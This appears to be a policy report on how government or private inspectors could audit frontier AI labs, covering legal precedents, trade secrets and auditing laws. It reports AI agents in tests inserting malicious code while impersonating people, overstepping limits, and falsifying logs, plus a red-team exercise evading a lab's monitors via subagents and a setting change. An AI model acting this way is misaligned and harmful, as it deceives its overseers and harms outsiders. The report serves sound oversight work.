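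In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier.

The testers' mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often the models would do this for ordinary customers.

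But it is good evidence that the earlier reviews were incomplete. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the risk from its models acting against people's wishes as "very low". By its September system card for Mythos 5.1, it had raised the rating to "low" after incidents in hacking tests. The behaviour that contributed to this change emerged about seven weeks after the June release, during an exercise meant to measure something else.

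UK AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It is also adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and tightening controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach. Testers now have to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be allowed by default. Restricting access makes another accident less likely, but real attackers can use the whole internet, so a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is.

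## How inspectors would work inside a lab

The "government auditors sitting in our buildings" that Altman wanted would need badges, desks, computer accounts, permission to question staff and somebody to report to. No federal law entitles them to any of this at a frontier lab. An inspection program could draw on the experience of private evaluators, who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and of officials who have worked inside nuclear plants, banks and drug factories for decades.

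### A visit, step by step

An agency first has to decide whether to warn the company of a visit. With notice, the company can vet the inspectors, set up their accounts and make the right staff available, but it can also tidy its records. Charnock and colleagues expect surprise visits to give a truer picture of ordinary work, though a lab might have to pause a large training run for one. They think surprise adds little when the evidence is hard to change quickly, such as months of server logs. A manager could, however, narrow an AI agent's permissions in minutes and widen them again after the visit. An agency could vet its inspectors and arrange their badges in advance, then choose the day without telling the company.

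Physical access is less useful to inspectors at a lab than at a factory, because the weights and logs may be in a cloud company's data centre in another state, and many engineers can work from home. A right of entry would therefore have to cover computer accounts as well as rooms. Inspectors could read most records through a read-only account. They would need a separate account for testing live safety systems, because such tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest tagging the testers' traffic so that staff can filter out the alarms, though the system under test must not be able to see the tag.

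Once inside, inspectors would examine five main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What inspectors would look for | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Undeclared training runs, or bad behaviour that appeared during training and later became invisible | Compare the logs with records of chip use, and test saved checkpoints |
| Internal test results | Failures that the company left out of its public report | Choose some tests and run them again |
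| Security controls | Who can copy the weights, and whether agents can escape from closed test systems | Attempt an escape under agreed limits |
| Incident records | How long staff took to notice a problem, and who decided to carry on | Follow one alarm from the first log entry to the final decision |
| Internal use of models | Which systems the models can reach, and which of their actions nobody monitors | Send harmless test traffic through the monitors |

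Paperwork alone can mislead an inspector. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Even a small gap can contain the most dangerous work, so an inspector would need a list of everything the monitors skip. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

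Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date quickly and findings about a company's governance to last much longer. Inspectors could therefore read the safety committee's minutes once or twice a year but check monitors and permissions every week.

Interviews can bring out problems that nobody has written down. Charnock and colleagues think staff may tell a visitor about concerns they have not raised with managers, but warn that staff may also censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the visitor cannot see. Inspectors would learn more if they chose the interviewees themselves and met them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. They should also interview enough people that managers cannot easily work out who complained. The law would have to protect those people from retaliation, as federal rules already do for nuclear workers.

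At the end of the visit, the inspectors would give the company a written list of problems and a deadline for responding. American drug inspectors already do this, and companies usually reply within 15 working days. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw criminals could exploit, if the delay has a fixed limit and the agency is told about the flaw at once. Inspectors should then test the repair, and test it again later in case an update has weakened it. Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates the filters in its monitoring system without measuring whether they still catch as much.

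### Nuclear plants, banks and drug factories

The resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are the closest match to Altman's phrase. The NRC stations at least two at each nuclear power plant. The plant's owner must give them an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and the staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived. Residents watch maintenance, attend meetings and read the plant's records of faults. The NRC can fine the owner or order the reactor to shut down.

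Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were on site at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate into the reactor's steel lid. Rust particles had been clogging filters, but neither the owner nor the inspectors worked out why. In late 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracks at similar reactors, drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. The next month workers found a hole in the lid about the size of a football, with only a thin steel lining holding in the pressurised water. The inspectors had access to the warning signs and the NRC had the power to act, but it delayed the shutdown because of the cost.

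A lab may change its models and monitors every week, whereas a reactor changes little from year to year. A reactor's licence also sets limits on temperature, pressure and leakage that an inspector can check, and nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for a lab's models and monitors. Two generalists who walked around the building would see very little, so a lab's resident inspectors would need to be able to search its code and logs.

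Large banks host far bigger teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently at those with more than $500 billion in assets. The examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the OCC can order a bank to stop a risky practice. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The examiners had relied too heavily on what the bank sent them. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports, and that the OCC had failed to follow up notices that the traders were breaking their risk limits.

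Silicon Valley Bank is an example of poor follow-up by supervisors. When it failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Weaknesses at an AI lab could also go unfixed if inspectors recorded them without setting deadlines for fixing them.

Bank examiners also have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Every trade has another party with its own record, and accounting rules determine how to value the trade. If an AI agent deceives its user, the only record may be in the lab's logs, and experts may disagree about whether the agent meant to deceive. AI inspectors would have to run more of their own tests than bank examiners do and make sure the lab could not delete the logs.

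The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often inspects a factory before approving a new drug. A small team, usually on site for only days, checks whether the plant can make the drug reliably, whether the process matches the company's application and whether the data in the application are genuine. The FDA can withhold approval if it isn't satisfied, and a company that turns inspectors away risks losing the right to sell drugs from that plant.

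The FDA approved a Chinese plant that made an ingredient for heparin, a blood thinner, without inspecting it, because officials had confused it with another plant with a similar name. In 2008 American authorities linked contaminated heparin to dozens of deaths. An inspection might not have prevented them, since the contaminant probably entered earlier in the supply chain and the standard tests could not detect it. But AI officials could make a similar mistake, because they will have to keep track of many model versions with almost identical names.

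The FDA's practice of comparing a product with its application would work well for AI models, although a lab, unlike a drug factory, keeps changing its product after approval. Officials could calculate a hash (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) for the weights they tested, then calculate it again later on the servers that customers use. If the codes matched, customers would be getting the weights that officials had tested, but inspectors would still need to check the filters and other software around the model.

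### What outsiders have found inside the labs

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how staff used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission.

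METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The evidence about motive was limited. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

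For the same report, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as an AI agent that wanted to avoid the company's monitors. Changing one software setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from a source that Anthropic did not monitor. The researcher also found that the monitors missed the work of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, and that simple tricks fooled the monitors even after a warning. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem within a day.

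METR's overall judgement was more reassuring than those results suggest. It noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model usually has to write down its reasoning to do something this difficult, so METR thought in the spring that the models available then would find the monitors very hard to disable. But Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, so METR's reassurance is less dependable for newer models.

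The exercise is good evidence for working on site. METR described the fault in the software setting as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, yet one person found it in three weeks. But METR had a researcher inside only one of the four companies, and much of what it knew about the others came from their answers to a questionnaire.

An investigation at OpenAI that summer was harder. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at the company but spent six. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries, using AI tools that cost roughly $400,000 to run and often made mistakes. About 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had used techniques for falsifying the commands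 or results shown in the log. The investigators could not question the model involved or search the infrastructure data directly. A government inspector with stronger legal powers would have had more access but still faced missing and falsified logs.

### The proposal for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues want such visits to become permanent. In September 2026 they proposed embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a lab with access like an employee's. The evaluators would first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.

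Evaluators would have the same access as staff who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. They would work in the lab continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from the report, but it could not remove a finding just because it looked bad. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and unresolved problems would go to the board. The most serious could eventually go to a government body, although Charnock and colleagues concede that this will be hard to arrange while the assessments are voluntary. They also see a risk that voluntary assessments will embarrass companies that take part and protect those that refuse, which is one reason to make them compulsory.

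The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on those terms and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

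OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

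Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the limits of its six-week visit, which starts in early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

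In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes a condition that bars Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously handicap a real inspector, since a worried engineer could tell Apollo about a problem that the public never hears of. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share his view of the programme. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

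Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. This helps readers, who can discount a result if they learn that the company refused an important request. But the evaluators still cannot get the evidence the company withheld, while a government with a legal right to that evidence could obtain it.

These pilots also give a rough idea of how many inspectors a government would need. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six people. At that rate, ten labs would need 60, slightly fewer than the OCC had at JPMorgan Chase alone. But six people might not be enough to cover a whole lab, since each of these teams has a limited task.

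### Entering without the company's consent

The labs invited all of the outside evaluators. To enter a lab against its owner's wishes, American officials would need a statute authorizing it, such as one proposed in a bill that would place federal evaluators in companies. They would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

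The main precedent is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). Bill Barlow, who owned a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho, refused to let a federal workplace-safety inspector into the non-public part of his premises without a warrant. A statute allowed the inspection, but the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed either consent or a warrant.

The Court made this kind of warrant fairly easy to get. Police normally have to show probable cause to believe a search will find evidence of a crime. A safety agency can instead show a judge that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. For AI, the plan might be to visit every frontier lab twice a year. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

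Closely regulated industries are an exception. *New York v. Burger* (1987) arose from a Brooklyn junkyard where police, who were inspecting without a warrant under a state law, found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for others like it:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
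- The law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

AI labs would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they need licences and follow many rules. It said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Frontier labs must report some information to states, but federal review of their models is voluntary, so the argument for treating them as closely regulated is weaker than it was for hotels.

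A detailed federal law could change that. In *Patel* the Court saw nothing inherently dangerous about running a hotel, but the government could argue that it is inherently dangerous to run a lab whose agents have broken into other organisations' systems. The industry's newness would not necessarily protect it either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court reasoned that if only a long history of regulation counted, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never face inspections without a warrant.

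The necessity condition would be harder to meet. The government could argue that a lab can delete files or change permissions within minutes. The lab could answer that a secret warrant would still keep the inspection a surprise, and that Congress could require companies to keep their logs. The lab has the better argument, and an agency that asked for warrants would lose little time and avoid years of litigation over the exception.

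A warrant authorises a particular search, so it suits visits better than permanent residence. Congress could instead make access a condition of a licence, as it is for nuclear plants, or of a government contract, though courts limit the rights that the government can ask people to give up in exchange for a benefit. A warrant does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Inspectors would need a separate legal power to compel an engineer to testify, and the engineer could still refuse to give self-incriminating answers.

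### Protecting weights and trade secrets

The main practical objection to inspection is that it gives more people a chance to steal or leak what a lab has spent billions of dollars developing. Even an honest inspector could lose a password. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who took over an evaluator's access might copy the model's weights, remove safety controls or insert a hidden way back in. They cite 2026 research on outside access by Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and her co-authors.

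Weights are easier to protect than ideas because the files are large. If each weight takes up two bytes, a model with 200 billion weights fills 400 gigabytes. An inspector's computer that could send out only one gigabyte a day would need more than a year to send the whole model. Even if a thief compressed the file to a quarter of its size, the transfer would take 100 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Most inspection work, such as reading incident records or interviewing staff, does not require access to the weights.

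Limits on file transfers won't protect a trade secret that an inspector can remember, such as why a lab's new training method works. The best protection is to let fewer people learn it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyse material that is too sensitive to share and report only the result, though inspectors would then have to trust that system. Gomez and colleagues describe several levels of access, secure reading rooms, and access that expires after a set time.

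Other fields already restrict outsiders who see confidential material. In American patent cases, experts may read a rival's source code on a secured computer from which they cannot take copies. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. International nuclear inspectors keep to agreed places. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an inspector could be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee, who can leave to join one immediately.

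Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The law gives less protection to papers that a company voluntarily shares with outsiders. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and labs fear they could be forced to hand over an evaluator's findings too. Congress has partly solved this problem for banks by letting them show a regulator a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else, and it could do the same for AI labs.

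Security rules can also weaken an inspection. A company that supplies the inspectors' laptops may be able to read their notes and see every file they open, so it could work out what they suspect. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control of this kind would undermine evaluators' independence. Inspectors could read the company's records on its computers but write their notes on a government machine that stays in a locked office on the premises.

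An agency that inspected every frontier lab would become a target for hackers, because it would hold a list of each lab's weaknesses. In 2015 the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken records of background checks on more than 21 million people. An AI inspectorate could reduce the danger by leaving detailed evidence at the lab and taking away only its conclusions. The company would then have custody of evidence that might be used against it, so inspectors should record a hash of each file before they leave and check the files against those hashes when they return.

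## Whether civil servants or private auditors should inspect

In the United States, federal officials inspect nuclear plants, private accountants audit company accounts, and aircraft manufacturers' own engineers do much of the work of certifying new planes. A government could likewise send officials to frontier labs, approve and supervise private auditors, or leave the inspecting to each lab's own audit staff and have outsiders check their work.

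| | Officials | Approved private auditors | The lab's own auditors, with outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Depends on whether experts will accept government pay | Can pay more, but few organisations have done this work | Know the lab's systems best |
| Speed | Slow to recruit, quick once they are resident | Can expand faster, but must agree terms with each lab | Can start as soon as an alarm sounds |
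| Access to secrets | Can see intelligence, and a law can open the lab's records to them | See what the contract or the law allows | See almost everything in the lab, but little intelligence |
| Independence | Free of the lab's money, but not of politics | Further from politics, but weak if the lab chooses and pays them | Weakest, since the lab controls their careers |
| Who answers for a mistake | The agency's head, to elected politicians | The audit firm, which can lose its approval or face a lawsuit | The lab, and whoever was supposed to check it |

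Officials have a clear advantage in handling secrets because they can hold security clearances and use intelligence reports. But politicians can replace them, as the Trump administration did with CAISI's new director within days of hiring him. If officials miss a danger, legislators can question the head of the agency. The victims will rarely win damages, though, because American law protects federal agencies from most claims over matters of judgement.

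A lab's own auditors know where the logs are and can read them within minutes, but they have difficulty getting managers to listen. OpenAI continued its hacking test before the Hugging Face break-in, although staff had seen warning signs. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. An audit team that reported to the board instead of to those executives might have done better. The board would still have depended on employees for information, so outsiders would need to repeat some of the team's checks.

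Boeing's 737 MAX shows how those outside checks can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. By late 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing made an automatic flight-control system more powerful, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane led the system to push the nose down, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

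The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became very safe, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. Boeing's engineers were also skilled enough to find the fault, but they worked for managers with a schedule to keep, and the FAA had too few people to make up for that. A government that relied on labs' own auditors would still need enough experts of its own to check the riskiest work directly, so it would save less money than it first appears.

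### What public testers can spend and pay

UK AISI has at least 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs with total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. In 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI, about a ninth of UK AISI's budget. That figure is two years old, and CAISI's workload has grown since.

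Pay is a particular problem for an American inspectorate. The salary cap for most federal employees is $197,200 in 2026, while frontier labs have advertised research jobs at over $300,000, excluding shares. An agency can offer interesting work and a sense of public duty, but it may lose inspectors just as they become useful.

The total cost would be modest. Ten labs might need 60 inspectors, who would cost $24 million a year at $400,000 each, including equipment and support. That is more than twice what Congress set aside in 2024, but little more than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Ten investigations like the one METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI would add $4 million for AI tools.

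Congress could therefore afford a public inspectorate, but finding 60 suitable people willing to work under federal pay rules would be harder. Congress could create a special pay scale, as it has for some financial regulators, or the agency could borrow staff from industry for a year or two. Borrowed staff would bring recent experience, but they might go easy on a company they hoped to return to.

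### The case for mainly private auditing

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues argue that private organisations should do most of the auditing and governments should supervise them. They doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise, or adapt quickly enough as models change. They also argue that having others do the auditing would keep one institution from holding too much power, since governments will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and use AI for national security.

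The paper proposes that governments set minimum standards of competence and independence for private auditors, approve or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards.

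Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to get some of this work. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. The paper also says that not all its authors endorse every claim.

The most useful contribution from Brundage and colleagues is to define how much an audit can establish. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to take on trust. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

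| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model through an interface, with safety filters on and off; its written reasoning; some company documents and interviews | Undisclosed models, paperwork that does not match practice, any deliberate concealment |
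| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key models; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | The full workings of every model, the training data, and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
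| 4. Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a lab secretly trains a second model. At the first level, the auditor asks the lab about other training runs and largely accepts its answer. At the second, the auditor reads samples of the computing records and might find the run.

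At the third level, the auditor adds up all the lab's computing. A lab with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounts for only 2.7 million, the missing 300,000 are equivalent to 10,000 chips running all month, which could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The auditor would therefore have to account for even small gaps. At the fourth level, the auditor assumes that the lab may have forged the records and checks the hardware independently.

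A lab can do well in an audit at one level and still have a problem that only a higher-level audit would reveal. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a lab's best-behaved product and misses a riskier internal model. A first-level audit is especially prone to this because it usually covers a single system. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

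They expected second-level audits to become possible by the middle of 2026. They thought that, with enough investment, the third level might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. The arrangements labs have made since then do not fit the scale neatly. Transluce's six-week visit to OpenAI is closest to the first level in length, although it includes an internal model. METR's team at Anthropic has some of the access that the third level requires, but not the authority to examine anything it wants.

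The argument for private auditors is strongest at the first two levels, where auditors mainly run tests, review documents and conduct interviews. Brundage and colleagues themselves think government will probably have to take part at the fourth level, because private auditors would lack legitimacy, enforcement powers and access to national security information. Some auditors might also need security clearances. If models become dangerous enough to need that much scrutiny, a government that had left all the work to private firms would have few experienced people to contribute. This is a good reason to put some officials on private audit teams from the start.

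### When companies pay their own auditors

The main objection to private auditing is that an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to please it. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged home loans into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the securities, and a bank that expected a poor rating could go to another agency. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating.

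In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis. The rating agencies had also misjudged house prices, so their fees were only part of the cause. Standard & Poor's settled government claims for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's settled for almost $864 million in 2017, about a decade after the damage was done.

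AI auditors could be even more dependent on their clients, because there are so few frontier labs. An auditor with four of them as clients, each paying $1 million a year, would lose a quarter of its income if one left, while the lab would save a trivial sum and could hire a more agreeable auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite Enron and Wirecard as audit failures in which the auditors relied on a few large clients. They propose that second-level auditors draw their income from a wider range of sources and wait before moving to or from a job at a lab. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

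There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

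Labs are harder to audit than chimneys because a second team can measure smoke again, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a lab's safety committee is doing its job. The payment scheme would still be easy to apply to labs. A government could charge ten labs $1 million each, put the money in a fund and choose the auditors itself. At first it would have few qualified organisations to assign at random, but a lab could no longer dismiss an auditor for finding a problem.

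### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House has so far asked labs to hire auditors without creating a public body to supervise them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but accounts from December list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

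Under the commitment, each company is to adopt controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give internal staff enough authority to oversee them. Outsiders are to assess those controls, and an independent committee of the company's board is to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He told reporters that the models were very complex and hard for someone to come in and examine. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the commitment as a start.

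The September document set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
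| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company rules that those safeguards must meet |
| End of January 2027 | A first compliance review by independent board members, as an aim only |

The date in the last row is a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then.

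Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but probably too little to arrange thorough access. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates also don't settle who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard applies, or whether the public or the government will read the results. Anthropic could arguably meet its deadline with the METR team already in its offices. Another company could hire an accounting firm to review its written policies for a month, which might not meet even the first assurance level.

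A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the commitment. Bad publicity may still have some effect, because six rivals made the same promise and reporters can ask each of them on 1 January which auditor it has hired. That pressure works best on promises that outsiders can check, such as naming an auditor. Few people can tell whether the auditor saw the right records.

Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually prefers light regulation, had reservations about the joint commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

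### California's auditing laws

California has begun to decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, though it has not required any company to hire an auditor. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks), and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

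The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for these organisations. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example because of a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. It will convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

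A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor the amount depends on the result. That rule would have stopped the rating agencies from making their full fee depend on whether a bank liked the rating, but the bank could still have gone to a different agency next time. California could reduce this problem by making companies keep the same auditor for several years, or by choosing the auditor for them.

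The law gives companies little reason to hire a verification organisation. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if an approved body had certified the model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Many companies would have wanted that protection, but it would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption, which reduces that risk but makes the scheme less attractive to companies.

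Late amendments weakened the bill further. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed changes on 24 August that removed a proposed state commission on AI safety and made clear that developers need not hire a verifier. It still thought a single-state scheme was premature. OpenAI, which endorsed both bills, also preferred a federal requirement. Lehane argued that Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He has a point about security, since having to open its systems to different auditors in every state would put a lab at serious risk.

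AB 1405 has more force but takes effect later. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor hired only to satisfy the White House commitment might not have to register. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

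An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law is looser and forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could apparently begin negotiating with the lab as soon as the audit ends, although a separate rule against conflicts of interest would cover some cases.

As of December 2026 both bills are law, but neither scheme is operating. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, says that law takes effect on 1 January and describes it as a voluntary framework. The six signatories of the White House commitment are due to hire their auditors a year before California's deadline for deciding what makes a good auditor.

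An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The requirement would work well with California's approach, which could give labs a way to tell which auditors are competent.

### Who sets the standard and who applies it

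Officials can also have too much control over their own work. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can check the result. The officials who chose the threshold are also the ones best placed to notice if it measures the wrong thing.

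As a remedy, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres. These private non-profit or university-run organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. The Defense Department would choose some of them to assess frontier models independently, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud-computing services in a similar way.

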